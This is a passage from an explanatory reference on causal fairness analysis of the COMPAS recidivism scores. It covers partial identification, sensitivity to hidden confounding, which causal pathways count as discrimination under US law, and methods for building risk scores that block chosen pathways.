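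Even when there are no hidden common causes, the data can sometimes give only a range for an answer. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies the share of people whom a treatment harms along each path, which even a randomised trial cannot determine. In the original county, the direct switch raises white defendants' rate of high-risk ratings from 30 to 35 percent. At one extreme, 5 percent of them move from low to high and nobody moves down. At the other, 35 percent move up and 30 percent move down. Yan and colleagues show that calculating the range separately for each kind of person and then averaging gives a narrower range. Doing this by age and record lowers the upper limit from 35 to 29 percent.

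### How Rho and colleagues sample models

Rho and colleagues apply partial identification to COMPAS scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Run Fast Causal Inference on the data to find the diagrams compatible with them. The algorithm marks the end of a link with a circle when it cannot tell whether an arrowhead belongs there.
2. Use background knowledge to discard diagrams and settle the remaining circles.
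3. For each diagram left, sample thousands of structural causal models that fit both the diagram and the data, and calculate the direct, indirect and spurious effects in each.
4. Pool the results, sort them, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The rest form the 95 percent interval.

The hidden factor in the third step could take any form, but Rho and colleagues prove that a hidden variable with a limited number of states can always reproduce the observed data and the effect in question. Race, charge degree, prior offences and score are each reduced to two values, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The method needs one more state than there are combinations, so 17 states are enough, though Rho and colleagues used 20.

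The sampler starts with random equations and assigns each defendant a hidden state that fits their recorded values. It then draws new probabilities for the states, based on how many defendants are in each, and repeats the process. Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000. In a test on 50,000 simulated cases, the intervals contained the true values of all three effects.

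These intervals can be narrower than the full range of possible values. When the data cannot distinguish between two models, how often each is sampled depends on the researchers' prior probabilities. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

### The COMPAS intervals

The table gives their 95 percent intervals, in percentage points, for the chance of a score above 5.

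| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, compared with all others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30, compared with under 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men, compared with women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effects run in the opposite direction from the other columns, so they are subtracted to get the raw gap. The positive figure for age therefore means older defendants would score higher if the tool treated them as young.

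Rho and colleagues report two main findings, a positive spurious effect for African-American defendants and a negative direct effect of older age. The finding about age is weaker than it sounds. Their interval for the direct effect, apparently of making young defendants older, is −23.5 to 0.1 points, which just includes zero. When they average the direct effect over all defendants, the interval is −0.4 to 9.8, which is mostly positive. The negative direction is probably right, but the better evidence for it is Rudin and colleagues' finding that the raw score falls with age. For sex, the diagram fixes some effects at zero, and the intervals for all the others include zero.

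Because the diagram has no arrows out of race, the spurious effect is the raw gap, which anyone can calculate from the data. In the full file of about 7,000 defendants, ordinary sampling error would give that gap a margin of about 2 points either way. This matches the interval for race, which is about 4 points wide, so the narrow interval does not show that the method precisely estimated a causal effect. Rho and colleagues also conclude that COMPAS meets Kusner's standard of counterfactual fairness for race, and this too follows from the missing arrows alone.

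The second step left only one diagram for each attribute. The method can pool several diagrams, but the intervals here don't include uncertainty about which diagram is right.

### Why the estimates for race disagree

Plečko and Bareinboim found that race had a direct effect of 5.5 points on the COMPAS rating, while Rho and colleagues, who include Bareinboim, reported a direct effect of zero. The two analyses differ in several ways.

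| | Plečko and Bareinboim | Rho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | White defendants and all others | African-American defendants and all others |
| High score | Apparently 5 or more | 6 or more |
| Raw gap | 16.9 points | 25.4 points |
| Criminal history | Three juvenile counts, prior offences, charge degree | More than two prior offences or not, charge degree |
| Role of age and sex | Confounders | Absent from the diagram for race |
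| Hidden common causes | Only between race and age or sex | Wherever the data and background rules allow |
| Arrows out of race | To the mediators and the score | None |
| Direct, indirect, spurious | 5.5, 7.5, 3 | 0, 0, 23.5 to 27.7 |

The raw gaps differ because the two analyses use different groups and cutoffs. One analysis groups Hispanic defendants with black defendants, for example, while the other groups them with white defendants. But only the missing arrows can make the direct and indirect effects exactly zero.

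*Mind the Gap* (2024), which also uses the standard fairness model, reports a significant direct effect of race on Northpointe's prediction and none on recorded recidivism. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses the same grouping of variables. These analyses do not settle whether the diagram is correct, because they share the data, the racial categories and the diagram, and so would share any error in the diagram.

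Each side makes a strong assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim rule out hidden links between race and the record or the score, while Rho and colleagues rule out any influence of race on the record. A diagram that allowed both would be easier to defend but would give a much less definite answer. The intervals for age, where the missing arrows from race are not a problem, suggest that the range for a direct effect could be tens of points wide.

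### A diagram without confounders

The transport method of Fernandes Machado and colleagues matches people by rank, and here it treats age as a mediator and recorded recidivism as the outcome. Giving non-white defendants the mediator values of comparable white defendants lowers their predicted recidivism by 6 points, and switching to the model fitted to white defendants lowers it by another 2, for a total of 8 points.

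Plečko and Bareinboim compared the same two groups and found 1.5 points direct, 4 indirect and 3 spurious. The transport diagram has no confounders, so those 3 spurious points must be counted as direct or indirect. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) attributes about 85 percent of the spurious effect in the COMPAS data to age and the rest to sex. If that proportion applies here, about 2.5 points should become indirect, because age is a mediator in the transport diagram, and the other 0.5 should become direct, because the diagram leaves out sex. This gives 2 points direct and 6.5 indirect, very close to the transport result. The match may be partly luck given the margins of error, but it suggests that the two studies differ more in how they label the gap than in what they found in the data.

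Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tried five other methods. The figures below are in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning lower predicted recidivism.

| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential transport | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| Transport of all mediators at once | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Linear equations | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Normalizing flows (a type of neural network) | −6 | 0 | −6 |
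| fairadapt (an R package) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Transport with a smoothing penalty | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Once non-white defendants are given the white group's mediators and model, their average prediction should equal the white rate. Each method's total should therefore be close to the raw gap, which was 8.6 points in Plečko and Bareinboim's data. The first three methods' totals are close to this gap. The last two are far below it, so their division into direct and indirect parts deserves little weight.

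### When algorithms draw the diagram

Discovery algorithms often disagree with one another and with experts, so they don't reliably settle arguments about which diagram to draw.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three causal discovery algorithms on the Adult data set, American census records that researchers use to predict income. The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. Greedy Equivalence Search also found the direct arrow, but no path from race to income. Fast Causal Inference could fully orient the arrows on only one path, from marital status to income, and left the influence of race, sex and age unresolved.

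Zanna and colleagues warn that a missing path does not prove there is no effect. "No race-related path was found with this method and these variables" is a much weaker claim than "race does not affect income". The same caution applies to the zeros for race in the COMPAS intervals. Zanna and colleagues recommend recording whether each finding is stable across plausible diagrams, sensitive to an assumption, or unresolved.

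Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared the effects estimated from different diagrams. They used records of 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. A medical expert helped them draw a reference diagram with 27 links. Four algorithms each recovered between 6 and 10 of these links.

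They then calculated effects under the expert's diagram and under the one learned by Fast Causal Inference. The effect of gender through ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was 3.59 percent under the expert's diagram and 2.41 percent under the learned one. Every other mediator in the expert's diagram became a confounder in the learned one. The direct effect changed from −6.88 to 3.17 percent, and the indirect effect from −4.48 to 5.03 percent.

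The changes of sign are less meaningful than they look, because the standard deviations under the expert's diagram were above 39 percentage points. The expert's diagram is also a doubtful standard, since it relies on one person's judgement and contains loops. The study shows more clearly that changing the diagram can move almost every variable from one category to another.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* measures this kind of disagreement for the Broward data by running a discovery algorithm on 100 random resamples. Without background knowledge, the runs produced 1,061 candidate diagrams, counting repeats. Placing race, age and sex first in the causal order reduced the count to 352. The diagrams then agreed more overall but less about which variables race influences.

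The researchers trained three classifiers to predict recorded recidivism without using race. They used each diagram to work out what a white defendant's record would have been had the defendant been black. Depending on the classifier, 27 to 42 percent of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction. For each classifier, the 95 percent interval across diagrams was less than 5 percentage points wide.

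A conclusion about bias can hold despite considerable doubt about individual arrows. But the conclusion here concerns the researchers' own classifiers, not the COMPAS score. The researchers also assume in every diagram that there are no hidden common causes, so the intervals would not widen even if a hidden factor caused much of the association between race and prior offences.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

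Sensitivity analysis starts from a finding and works out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to remove it. In the simplest version, the hidden factor is a yes-or-no variable that adds the same amount to everyone's chance of a high-risk rating:

bias = effect of the factor on the rating × difference in how common it is between the groups

The poor birthplaces in the county add 20 percentage points and are 25 percentage points more common among black defendants, so they account for 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is the whole direct effect.

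The same calculation applies to the 5.5-point direct effect on COMPAS ratings. In Rho and colleagues' data, defendants under 30 were 20 points more likely than older ones to get a high score. To explain the whole direct effect, a hidden factor that added as much would have to be 27.5 points more common among non-white defendants than among white defendants of the same age, sex and recorded history. A difference of about 19 points would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero. That is a large imbalance for one factor, but several weaker ones could add up to it, and most of the score's inputs are missing from the data.

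Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a more general method for the standard fairness model. They allow race to share hidden causes with the outcome, the mediators or the confounders, and limit the strength of this confounding with a number, Γ (gamma). A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and higher values give a wider range of possible effects.

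A simplified calculation for the county shows the idea. As before, the analyst uses q, the rate of high-risk ratings among black defendants of a given age and record, for white defendants with the same age and record. Now suppose the two groups differ in some hidden characteristic, but no value of it is more than Γ times as common in one group as in the other. High-risk ratings can then be at most Γ times as common as the analyst assumed, and at least 1/Γ times as common. The same limits apply to low-risk ratings. The white defendants' rate must therefore lie between

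max[q/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − q)] and min[Γq, 1 − (1 − q)/Γ]

Averaging these limits over the white defendants' ages and records, and subtracting their actual rate of 30 percent, gives the following ranges:

| Γ | Direct effect in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 2.4 to 7.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 to 10.1 |
| 1.5 | −5.2 to 16.8 |

In the worst case, where the hidden characteristic influences the rating as much as the limits allow, the effect could disappear once Γ is slightly above 1.2. Being born in a poor place is 1.8 times as common among the county's black defendants, but it only just removes the effect because its influence on the rating is moderate.

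Data alone can't determine the right value of Γ. Schröder and colleagues suggest choosing it from knowledge of the subject or with rules of thumb based on the data. On simulated data, their ranges contained the true effects as long as Γ was high enough, whereas estimates that assumed no hidden factors were wrong. They also applied the method to data on American prison sentences, but not to COMPAS.

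Simply comparing error rates instead would not avoid the problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) tested the most common measures of parity between groups on 14 data sets with three types of classifier, and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the results.

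## Which pathways count as discrimination

A causal diagram shows the routes by which a gap could arise, but not which of them are unfair. In the accounting example above, a company hires men and women equally often because the effects of the women's better test results and younger age cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that whether this is fair depends on why the women are younger. If women choose to move to other professions later in life, the cancellation may be acceptable, but if something drives them out, it may be unfair. The data and the dashed link between sex and age are the same in both cases.

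*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that judging whether a path is discriminatory takes ethical and sociological thought and may be impossible from a data set alone. The judgment can also depend on the job. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of a physical fitness test, which may be a proper requirement for construction workers but not for accountants. The path from sex through the test to the hiring decision could therefore be discriminatory for one job and not the other.

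### The path through the prior record

For COMPAS, the most disputed path is this one:

race → prior record → score

One argument for allowing the pathway through the criminal record is that the record predicts re-arrest. In an experiment on the Broward data, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* found that predictions became less accurate as researchers removed more of the racial differences that enter the predictions through offence counts and charges.

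Another argument is that people are responsible for what they do. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, relates this to attribution theory, the part of psychology that studies how people explain events. If a student fails an exam, someone who blames laziness will think the exam fair, but someone who blames bad teaching will not. Similarly, a person who attributes a long record to the defendant's own choices will see nothing wrong with a score that counts it.

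Chiappa and Isaac argue that the path is unfair because the record also depends on the police. Lam adds that past discrimination can persist in present data, so a model that ignores race can still pass it on. The evidence on policing supports the case against the path more strongly for drug offences than for violent ones.

Knowing whether people attribute an outcome to internal or external causes doesn't tell us whether it is unfair, though Lam writes that this is all we need to know. Someone can hold a man responsible for carrying drugs and still object that the police would never have searched him in another part of town. A person who blames unequal policing for part of a record can still want a judge to know about three robberies.

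The arrow from race to prior record is difficult to judge partly because it covers both offending and policing. Many people would permit the effect through offending but forbid the one through policing. In the first invented model above, race adds two prior offences to the record and so two points to the score. If one of those offences reflects more offending and the other heavier policing, only one of the two points is acceptable on this view. But the data would look the same if both offences came from policing, or neither. *Fairness in Machine Learning* mentions that a path can be only partially fair but leaves this case out for simplicity, although it is probably the usual case for COMPAS.

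Deciding that a path is unjust also doesn't settle who is to blame for it. In a 2023 version of their paper, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society may be "guilty" of steering women away from some departments at Berkeley even if the university did not discriminate. Similarly, Northpointe did not make the arrests, but it chose to count them, and the county chose to use the resulting score.

### Resolving variables and proxies

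Several research groups have proposed formal ways to record such judgements on a diagram. In their 2017 paper *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts. Unresolved discrimination is possible if a chain of forward arrows leads from race to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

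If the analyst labels prior offences as resolving, the path through them is acceptable, but the direct arrow from race to the score is not. By using this label, the analyst also accepts everything earlier on the path, including any unequal policing that lengthened the record.

A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that the analyst does not accept as a basis for the decision. Proxy discrimination occurs if setting the proxy to a different value would change the predictions. To avoid it, a tool must satisfy

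P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

for every pair of values p and p′ of the proxy P. With prior offences as the proxy, the first invented model fails this test, because setting everyone's record to one offence gives white defendants a mean score of 3 and setting it to four gives them a mean of 6.

The two definitions treat unlabelled variables in opposite ways. If charge degree is unlabelled, the path from race through charge to the score is unresolved discrimination, because no resolving variable blocks it, but not proxy discrimination, because charge hasn't been named as a proxy. Neither definition covers age and sex when they are confounders, because no chain of forward arrows leads from race through them.

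### Permitted and forbidden paths

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along paths that the analyst has disallowed. They let the analyst set limits on the size of this effect, usually zero.

Nabi and Shpitser draw support from a 1996 decision of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It held that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. They translate this into the nested counterfactual Y(x1, W(x0)), which changes race but keeps the qualifications unchanged, so the court's question concerns the direct effect.

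Their approach can also treat a criminal record as the protected attribute, since some US states forbid discrimination against people with past convictions. In their invented data, an employer hires 6 percent of applicants with convictions and 5 percent of those without. Nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, and the employer prefers men, which hides the discrimination against people with convictions. With equal numbers of men and women in each group, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of applicants with convictions and 12.5 percent of those without.

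Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. Kusner's counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if the person's race had been different along every path. Chiappa and Gillam require this only for the unfair paths, and Chiappa published a later version of the work in 2019. The black defendant with four prior offences and a score of 8, from the start of this reference, shows what the choice of paths does:

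| Forbidden paths | Score after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Direct path | 7 |
| Path through the prior record | 6 |
| Both | 5 |

Every row uses the same diagram and equations, so people who agree on all the facts could still defend any of the four scores.

Paths that share an arrow need more care. Suppose we object to the influence of race on juvenile offences but accept its separate influence on adult offences. Juvenile offences may also lead to adult ones, so part of the adult record comes from something we reject. In a linear model like Chiappa and Gillam's, the forbidden effect is

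(race → score) + (race → juvenile) × [(juvenile → score) + (juvenile → adult) × (adult → score)]

where each arrow stands for the size of that influence. If every arrow adds one unit, the forbidden effect is 1 + 1 × (1 + 1 × 1) = 3 points. The only permitted path, from race through adult offences alone, adds one more. Deleting juvenile offences from the formula would remove just one of the three forbidden points, because the adult record would still contain their influence.

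### Business necessity sets

Plečko and Bareinboim borrow the term "business necessity" from employment law, where it means a legitimate reason for using a requirement that disadvantages one group. Their business necessity set contains the variables whose influence the analyst accepts. In the standard fairness model, it can include the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. Because it can include confounders, this method covers age and sex, which the definitions above leave out.

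The example in the *COMPAS* tutorial is an imaginary lawsuit that ProPublica brings over racial discrimination. The judge rules that using age, prior offences and charge degree is acceptable but that using sex and juvenile offences is not.

| Variable | Kilbertus and colleagues | Nabi and Shpitser; Chiappa and Gillam | Imaginary ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |
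| Sex | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Prior offences | One label for the variable | A label for each path through it | Allowed |
| Charge degree | One label for the variable | A label for each path through it | Allowed |
| Juvenile offences | One label for the variable | A label for each path through it | Forbidden |

The ruling allows some variables in each group but not others, so the direct, indirect and spurious effects alone don't show how much of the disparity is acceptable. The spurious effect of 4 points must be divided between age and sex. If age accounts for about 85 percent of it, as in the earlier analysis of spurious variations, about 3.4 points are acceptable and the 0.6 points due to sex are not.

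The indirect effect of 5.7 points must be divided among juvenile offences, prior offences and charge degree. This requires specifying the arrows between these mediators, which the standard fairness model leaves out, and deciding how to treat juvenile offences that lead to adult ones, which the imaginary judge did not address. The tutorial divides the gap in recorded recidivism, but a lawsuit over the use of these variables in COMPAS would require dividing the gap in scores.

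Whether confounders count can determine whether a score is found discriminatory. Under Rho and colleagues' diagram, race has no effect on the score, so no choice of forbidden causal paths could reveal discrimination by race. Yet they describe their result as evidence of racial bias through a spurious path, and suggest that it may explain the unequal error rates. A business necessity test that disallowed confounders would support their reading, because it would count the entire 25-point gap as discrimination.

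### From statistical parity to predictive parity

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, also by Plečko and Bareinboim, uses business necessity to connect two rival definitions of fairness. Statistical parity means that each group gets high-risk ratings equally often. Predictive parity is essentially calibration, the standard that Northpointe said COMPAS met. A tool cannot meet both standards if the groups' recidivism rates differ.

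Earlier work on forbidden paths required their effects to be zero but set no limit on the others. The paper adds a limit:

- If a path is not a business necessity, its effect on the prediction must be zero.
- If it is, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome.

For example, if differences in prior offences add 4 points to the racial gap in recidivism, a tool that is allowed to use prior offences can add 4 points to the gap in predictions but not 8.

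If no path is a business necessity, every effect must be zero, which gives statistical parity. If every path is one, the prediction must reproduce all of the racial difference in the outcome, as predictive parity requires. Allowing only some paths gives standards in between.

The first invented model shows why predictive parity requires this. Suppose the outcome is the number of later arrests, which equals 2 + X + W on average, and a tool predicts that average. A black defendant with a prediction of 6 has three prior offences, the average for black defendants. A white defendant with the same prediction has four, three more than the white average. Race adds three arrests for the first defendant, and unobserved factors add three for the second. The prediction is equally accurate for both only because it includes the whole effect of race.

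The matching rule does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants are re-arrested, and race is the only thing that affects re-arrest. A tool gives high ratings to 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants, chosen at random within each group. The effect of race on ratings equals its effect on re-arrest, so the tool satisfies the rule. But among defendants with high ratings, 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants are re-arrested, so predictive parity fails.

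For their test on COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that lets a tool reflect racial differences in age and sex but not any direct or indirect effect of race. They compare the COMPAS rating with a predictor they adjusted to meet this standard. The table gives each path's contribution to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points.

| | Recorded recidivism | COMPAS rating | Adjusted predictor |
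|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails the direct and indirect tests because both effects should be zero and neither is. It passes the spurious test, where the difference from recorded recidivism is small enough to be due to chance. The adjusted predictor passes all three tests. It is also closer to statistical parity than COMPAS, but its predictions are less well calibrated.

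A more lenient court might also allow the mediators. COMPAS would then have to match the indirect effect on recidivism, which it exceeds by 2.7 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 2 points, so COMPAS would probably fail again. But the cutoff between low and high ratings could explain the excess, as we saw above. Comparing effects on estimated probabilities would be a fairer test.

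Plečko and Bareinboim then built predictors for all four possible business necessity sets, always removing the direct effect. The racial gap in predictions was smallest and calibration was worst when the set was empty. Allowing both confounders and mediators produced the largest gap and the best calibration. Allowing only confounders or only mediators gave results in between, and the confounders made little difference.

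The two definitions still conflict, although the paper calls this a reconciliation, so a county has to choose. It now chooses a list of acceptable causal paths instead of a statistical criterion, which is an improvement because people can argue about whether prior offences or age should count. The choice also depends on trusting the recidivism records, since a tool that matches them reproduces any unfairness they contain, as the perfect-predictor argument showed.

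### Comparison with US law

American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect and disparate impact to any indirect or spurious effect outside the business necessity set.

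In *COMPAS Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim go further and report "prima facie evidence against Northpointe" of discrimination forbidden by the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. Prima facie evidence is enough to require an answer from the other side, and their estimates do not meet that standard for several reasons.

The clause restrains governments, and Northpointe is a private company. A claim would more naturally be against Broward County, which used the scores.

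When a rule does not mention race, the clause also forbids only intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity did not make the test unconstitutional without proof of a discriminatory purpose. A disparity can be part of that proof but is rarely enough on its own.

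*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) is closer to the COMPAS case because it concerned criminal punishment and a statistical study. Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on research showing that killers of white victims were much more likely to be sentenced to death, even after adjusting for many other factors. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him because he had not shown that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. By the same reasoning, even a perfect estimate of the direct effect of race on COMPAS ratings would not establish a violation.

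The direct effect may also come from the missing questionnaire answers, and the decomposition does not show that Northpointe chose those questions because they would raise black defendants' scores.

Disparate-impact law does not require proof of intent, but it applies only where a statute or regulation provides for it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Plečko and Bareinboim often cite, governs employment, and the Fair Housing Act governs housing. Neither covers risk scores for defendants. Title VI of the 1964 act covers programmes that receive federal money, which can include sheriffs' offices and courts. But the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, so enforcement depends on federal agencies.

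Even where disparate-impact law applies, courts ask whether the defendant's policy caused the disparity, whereas the COMPAS decomposition estimates the effects of race. Lecture slides by Bareinboim and Plečko quote a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, which held that a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can identify a policy that caused it. Meeting this test in Broward would require knowing how the racial gap in detention would have changed if judges had not seen the scores.

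The business necessity set, the formal version of business necessity, also omits the search for less discriminatory alternatives. In a traditional Title VII case, the employer can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. A court might accept prior offences as a basis for a score and still prefer a tool that counted only convictions, if that tool predicted equally well with a smaller racial gap.

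### Disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to start repealing the rules behind it. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. This change matters most for COMPAS because those regulations applied to police forces, jails and courts that received the department's grants.

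Other agencies followed in 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission said that bringing disparate impact cases would exceed its authority. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department withdrew part of its civil rights rules in June. In July, the Education Department stopped counting a school policy's disproportionate harm to one group as discrimination unless the discrimination was intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

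The Justice Department also challenged disparate impact in employment. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes a June opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The opinion rejects the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports that the department alleges the guidelines pressured employers to consider race in hiring and promotion. Hill (2026), in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*, reports that civil rights advocates fear the opinion will make workplace discrimination harder to prove. According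 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the White House is to review an EEOC proposal to rescind the decades-old guidelines.

The opinion would make business necessity much easier to establish. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and background checks would be presumed to be job-related. By analogy, almost any variable that helps predict re-arrest would belong in the business necessity set for COMPAS. That would allow the path through the prior record and bring the legal standard close to predictive parity. But courts do not have to adopt this view, and workers can still sue under Title VII, into which Congress wrote disparate impact in 1991.

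## Building risk scores that block chosen pathways

Once a county has decided which paths from race its risk score may use, analysts have to build a score that excludes the others. Two simple remedies, deleting race from the inputs and forcing racial groups to have the same average score, do not control the paths separately.

### Why the simple remedies fail

The salary example from Plečko and Bareinboim's 2022 paper shows the problem with both. Let X be 0 for women and 1 for men, let W be performance at work and Y salary, and let the remainders average zero:

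W := −X + U_W

Y := X + W + U_Y

Women's better performance and the extra pay for men cancel out, so average salaries are equal.

A model that predicts salary without gender can use only performance, which gender still influences. If there are as many women as men and U_W has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction is 0.4 + 0.8W. This prediction averages 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men, so removing gender from the model creates a gap that is not in the actual salaries.

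In the first invented COMPAS model, race adds one point to the score directly and two through prior offences. Under the same assumptions about group sizes and variance, deleting race leaves a gap of 2.5 points instead of the expected two. This is because prior offences now partly stand in for race, and the model gives each one 1.25 points instead of 1. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* reports the same kind of shift in simulated data.

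Removing race from a model's inputs can make fair predictions unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that uses car colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses colour but ignores race will overcharge this group. In a linear model, adding race to the inputs solves the problem, because the insurer can then work out how aggressive a driver is from colour and race together.

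Suppose the company in the salary example requires equal average predictions for women and men. The prediction X + W meets this requirement because it averages zero for both groups, but it gives a man one unit more than a woman with the same performance. The direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of −1 cancel, and the requirement restricts only their sum.

### Predicting from what race does not influence

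Counterfactual fairness, the criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed, compares each person with a counterfactual version of the same person. For someone in group x0 with mediators w, it requires

P(Ŷ(x1) = y | X = x0, W = w) = P(Ŷ(x0) = y | X = x0, W = w)

for every possible prediction y, and the same with the groups exchanged. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor meets this standard if it uses only things the protected attribute does not influence. They describe three ways to find such things, each with stronger assumptions than the last:

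1. Use only observed variables that the attribute does not influence. In the COMPAS data, these would be age and sex.
2. Assume a hidden cause, such as a student's knowledge, and estimate it from the variables it affects.
3. Assume a full set of equations, work out each person's remainders, and predict from those.

The third way needs a complete causal model as well as data. In the first invented model, a black defendant with four prior offences and a white defendant with two each have one more than their group's average, so U_W = 1 for both and they get the same prediction.

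Kusner and colleagues tested the idea by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 with every variable included and 0.894 without race and sex. The fair predictors had errors of 0.929 using estimated knowledge and 0.918 using remainders, 5 to 6 percent larger than with every variable included.

The equations are the weak point because even experiments generally cannot test them, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, describes a predictor that measures how many standard deviations each person is above or below their own group's average. If the measurements follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both. But they are counterfactually fair only if each person would keep the same relative position in the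 other group, which nobody can observe. Silva, a co-author of the 2017 paper, uses the example to rebut a published claim that counterfactual fairness and statistical parity are equivalent.

The original criterion also restricts only the total effect of the attribute. In the salary example, the −X in performance (W) cancels the added X, so X + W equals U_W, which gender does not influence. The prediction X + W is therefore counterfactually fair, even though it favours men over women with the same performance. Anyone who objects to the direct path itself needs a criterion that restricts individual paths.

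### Constraining selected effects

Nabi and Shpitser's method restricts separate paths during fitting. The analyst supplies the data, a diagram, the forbidden paths and a limit on the effect along them. The method then has three steps:

1. Write the forbidden effect as a formula that the data can fill in.
2. Among the models that keep this effect within the limit, find the one that fits the data best.
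3. Use that model to predict outcomes for new people.

They tried this on the COMPAS data, predicting recidivism and forbidding the direct effect of race. In the unrestricted model, the odds of recidivism were 1.3 times as high if race changed from white to black and the prior record stayed the same. When they required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8 to 66.4 percent. Removing race from the model altogether reduced it to 64.0 percent.

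The restricted model may have done better than the model without race because it could still use race, as long as the average effect stayed small. Limiting only the average is also a weakness, because a model could raise the predictions for half of the black defendants, lower them for the other half, and still satisfy the limit. Kusner and colleagues criticise average criteria for this reason. The method also relies on every assumption behind the effect formula, including that there are no hidden common causes.

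### Adapting the data

The fairadapt package, which implements a 2020 method by Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen, changes the data instead of the model. The analyst supplies a diagram that includes the arrows between the mediators and chooses a reference group, such as white defendants. Like the rank-matching method of Fernandes Machado and colleagues, the package takes the mediators in causal order and replaces each non-white defendant's value with the one at the same rank among comparable white defendants. It then adapts the outcomes in the training data in the same way. The analyst can train any prediction model on the adapted data.

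New defendants' data go through the same adaptation before the model scores them. The analyst can allow some paths by leaving variables unchanged if their influence is acceptable.

Fairadapt's main assumption is that people would keep their rank if their race were different, which is as untestable as the equations above. Ranks are also ambiguous when many people share a value, as with the many Broward defendants who have no juvenile offences. In the comparison by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, fairadapt accounted for only about a third of the racial gap, so an analyst should check how much of the gap remains after adaptation.

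### What each blocked path costs on COMPAS

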